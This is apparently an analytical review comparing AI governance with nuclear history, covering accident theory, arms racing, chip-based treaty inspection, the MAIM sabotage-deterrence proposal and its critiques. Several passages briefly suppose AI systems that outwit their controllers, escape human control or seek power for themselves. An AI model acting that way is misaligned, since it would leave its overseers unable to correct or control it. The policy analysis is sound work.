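The comparison is more useful for accidents, because it is then mainly about organisations. Perrow's and Sagan's explanations of why dangerous systems fail do not depend on nuclear technology. AI companies and the militaries that buy from them can also have complicated, fast-moving systems and staff with reasons to hide their mistakes.

Panda attributes the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, such as the Cuban missile crisis, largely to misperception, poor communication and bad incentives. He expects the pressure to release AI quickly and skimp on testing to cause similar trouble, so building systems that pursue the right goals would not be enough. He also thinks militaries should vet the people who run powerful AI systems, as the United States vets its nuclear staff.

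The nuclear record gives good reason to expect frequent AI failures, but it is much weaker evidence of how bad they will be, which depends on facts about AI. A flaw in a popular model is present in every copy, so thousands of organisations could have the same failure on the same day. But AI developers, like airlines, see many small failures and can learn from them, whereas nobody can use small nuclear wars this way. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review therefore look to aviation and nuclear power for ways to report accidents. One suggests that developers decide in advance which kinds of failure they must report.

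### Racing

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany never came close, and Allied investigators had found this out by the end of 1944. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on moral grounds.

AI could follow the same course because, as Peter W. Singer argued, many leaders think a rival's lead could be decisive. One model in Hatz's review combines a nuclear arms race with a race between companies for a patent. In this model, competition is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched, and spending on safety can even raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

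Companies do most of the racing in AI, and they would compete for customers even without a foreign rival. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would therefore slow AI less than better relations between Washington and Moscow might have slowed the nuclear arms race. But private development makes one kind of restraint easier, because a government can regulate the companies on its own territory, while no authority could regulate the United States and the Soviet Union.

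Countries also don't always build what they fear others will build. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Many others could have built the bomb but decided they were safer without it, often because the United States promised to protect them. So the nuclear age is good evidence that the leading rivals will race, but not that other countries will join them.

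### Treaties, inspectors and computer chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Panda describes it as a three-part bargain. Countries without the bomb promise never to get one, they receive peaceful nuclear technology and accept inspections in return, and the nuclear-armed members promise to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members aren't secretly diverting nuclear material into weapons. The agency is a popular model for AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both pointed to it.

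Inspectors can do their job because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning enriched uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. Panda warns that "fissile material is not compute", and the two differ in several ways that affect inspection.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
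|---|---|---|
| Who controls production | In weapons programmes, always governments | A few companies, mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States |
| How much is dangerous | The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold for one bomb | No agreed amount, and better methods lower it |
| How to detect it | It gives off radiation | Chips don't, though large data centres give off a lot of heat |
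| Peaceful use | Many power reactors need no bomb-grade material | Peaceful and harmful systems use the same chips |
| Making more | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone with the files can copy a trained model |

The hardest problem is probably that the threshold for AI moves. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs within fairly narrow limits, so inspectors can use the same figure for decades. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed to train a dangerous AI system every year. A treaty that banned training runs on 100,000 chips would have to ban runs on about 3,100 after five years to prevent the same system, and by then many more organisations could afford a run of that size.

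Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, conclude that the nuclear model won't work for AI. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders can't get the restricted goods elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to learn to make their own. They also argue that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather rely on bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

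Their case against a permanent lockdown is convincing, but their case against temporary controls is weaker because they accept that export restrictions can delay competitors. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences. Some of the researchers in Hatz's review are also more hopeful about inspection. One argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

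Klyman and Piliero suggest that when governments can't restrict who has AI, they restrict what they do with it. Their model is the agreement that American and Soviet warships would avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, which put no limits on the ships themselves. They also note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for locking nuclear weapons, because each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure. Rivals might share AI safety methods for the same reason. Another study in Hatz's review adds that sharing safeguards takes a lot of trust when the technology is complicated, since explaining a safeguard can reveal how the system behind it works.

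In a 2023 essay for *Time*, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Heidy Khlaaf criticised AI leaders for invoking nuclear dangers when they discuss hypothetical future systems. Khlaaf is an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants. Nuclear regulators deal with actual plants, and an operator has to show that a plant is safe before running it. On this view, AI companies that want nuclear-style regulation should accept the same burden of proof for the products they sell now. Her proposal avoids many of the problems with treaties because it needs neither a scarce material nor an agreement with China. But engineers can specify what a reactor must never do much more easily than they can for a general-purpose AI.

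Critics usually list these differences to show that the nuclear comparison misleads. Several of them would make a dangerous AI harder to control than the bomb, since software is easy to copy and private firms are spread across many countries. Rehman (2025), in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, adds that nuclear security is about controlling people, while AI safety may also mean controlling a system that can outwit them. So someone can reject the IAEA as a model for AI and be more worried about AI as a result. AI's generality, however, also means that strict controls would deprive people of far more benefits than controls on plutonium do.

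### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most ambitious attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. It works like this:

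1. A state that alone controlled superintelligent AI might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system and endanger them all.
2. Rival states know this and spy on each other's AI projects.
3. If one state seems to be getting close, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. Every state expects this, so none makes an all-out attempt.

Sabotage could begin with hidden cyberattacks to spoil a training run and could escalate, in the extreme case, to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues think states are already heading for this situation without any treaty. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals verify which projects are harmless. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems developing better AI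 systems without human researchers.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they could miss a breakthrough that comes from a better algorithm. The DeepSeek model that surprised American officials in January 2025 had needed much less equipment than its American competitors. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. Because each side would know that the other could make this mistake, both would have a motive to strike first.

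Nuclear powers had an easier task in this respect, because nuclear tests can release radioactive dust, which an AI breakthrough would not. In 1949 American aircraft carrying paper filters collected dust from the first Soviet test. Even with this evidence, according to Panda, President Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. That is true, but a mistaken report can lead to conflict in more ways when a government plans to sabotage its rivals on suspicion. Their better reply is that MAIM includes inspections, which would reduce such mistakes, though it is unclear whether rivals would allow inspectors inside their most valuable laboratories.

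A second objection, from three RAND researchers, is about incentives. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses it too, so the threat may not give anyone a reason to stop. Let V be the value of winning the race, q the probability that sabotage succeeds, and C any further harm that the saboteurs inflict. Counting the outcome of giving up as zero, a state does better by racing if:

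(1 − q) × V > q × C

If C is zero, racing is worthwhile unless the sabotage is certain to succeed. If C equals V, the threat deters once q passes 50%, and if C is ten times V, it deters once q is just over 9%. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities, which makes C enormous, so even a doubtful threat of it can deter. MAIM threatens milder harm, so its threats need to be much more reliable to deter.

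Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might choose slower and less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it carried on, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is a much weaker claim than that MAIM would deter every state from racing.

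Critics also doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. One of them, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. They also think that a vague threshold can deter, and point out that laws often use words such as "reasonable". But such laws rely on courts to settle disagreements about what is reasonable, and no court could settle a dispute between China and the United States over the threshold before one of them attacked.

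*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy made a similar remark during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The paper also raises a concern with no nuclear equivalent. States in a long standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side while policing rivals, and such systems might be more likely to seek power for themselves.

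Despite its name, MAIM is more like attempts to stop other countries from getting the bomb than like MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These efforts have a mixed record, since North Korea got its weapons anyway.

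None of those countries could have answered with a large nuclear arsenal. When China was developing its first bomb in the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country like Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI. The proposal, which began as a comparison with nuclear weapons, could therefore lead to a nuclear war over AI. Its milder parts, such as inspections and limits on data centres, carry less of this risk and look much more like ordinary arms control.

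### What the failure to disarm implies

More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, its nuclear-armed members still have their weapons. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the United States, Russia and China are upgrading their arsenals and want weapons that are more usable in regional wars. People who worry about AI can draw two different lessons from this.

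One lesson is that governments should act early, before they depend on the technology. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all did work that could have led to a bomb but stopped before they had one. Some of them may have wanted the bomb less, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop. Still, it was surely easier to press a country that did not yet rely on the bomb for its safety.

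Dependence on AI could grow in a similar way. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that people may hand over so many tasks to AI that they can't take them back. A hospital that had replaced half its staff with software could not quickly switch the software off, even if its managers had come to distrust it. Secrecy is unlikely to give developers extra time. Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, and according to one historical study in Hatz's review, a leading AI laboratory would have rivals close behind it and little time left for safety work at the end.

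But early action failed in the nuclear case too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. Governments did not create the first international nuclear authority until over a decade after the war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from building their own. Acting early seems to work best on countries that have not started, and badly on a rival that is slightly behind. The AI rivalry between China and the United States is something like the second case.

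The other lesson is that restraint won't work at all. Governments have kept nuclear weapons that earn them nothing and could kill hundreds of millions of people, so they will hardly give up AI, which also makes them rich. Someone who believes this should spend less effort on treaties and more on defences, such as better monitoring for new diseases.

This pessimism is based on confusing a failure to abolish nuclear weapons with a failure to restrain them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, so governments got rid of more than four-fifths without agreeing to eliminate the rest. Few people propose abolishing AI. Most proposals would limit particular uses or the most powerful systems, which is closer to the nuclear agreements that partly succeeded than to disarmament.

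Both lessons are about how to handle a dangerous technology, so a critic who thinks AI is fairly harmless can accept either of them. Supporters of nuclear disarmament have more reason than most to take the first lesson seriously, because they have watched governments promise for decades to give up weapons they had come to rely on. If there is good evidence that an AI system could do harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons, that experience is a reason to limit the system before armies and companies come to depend on it.
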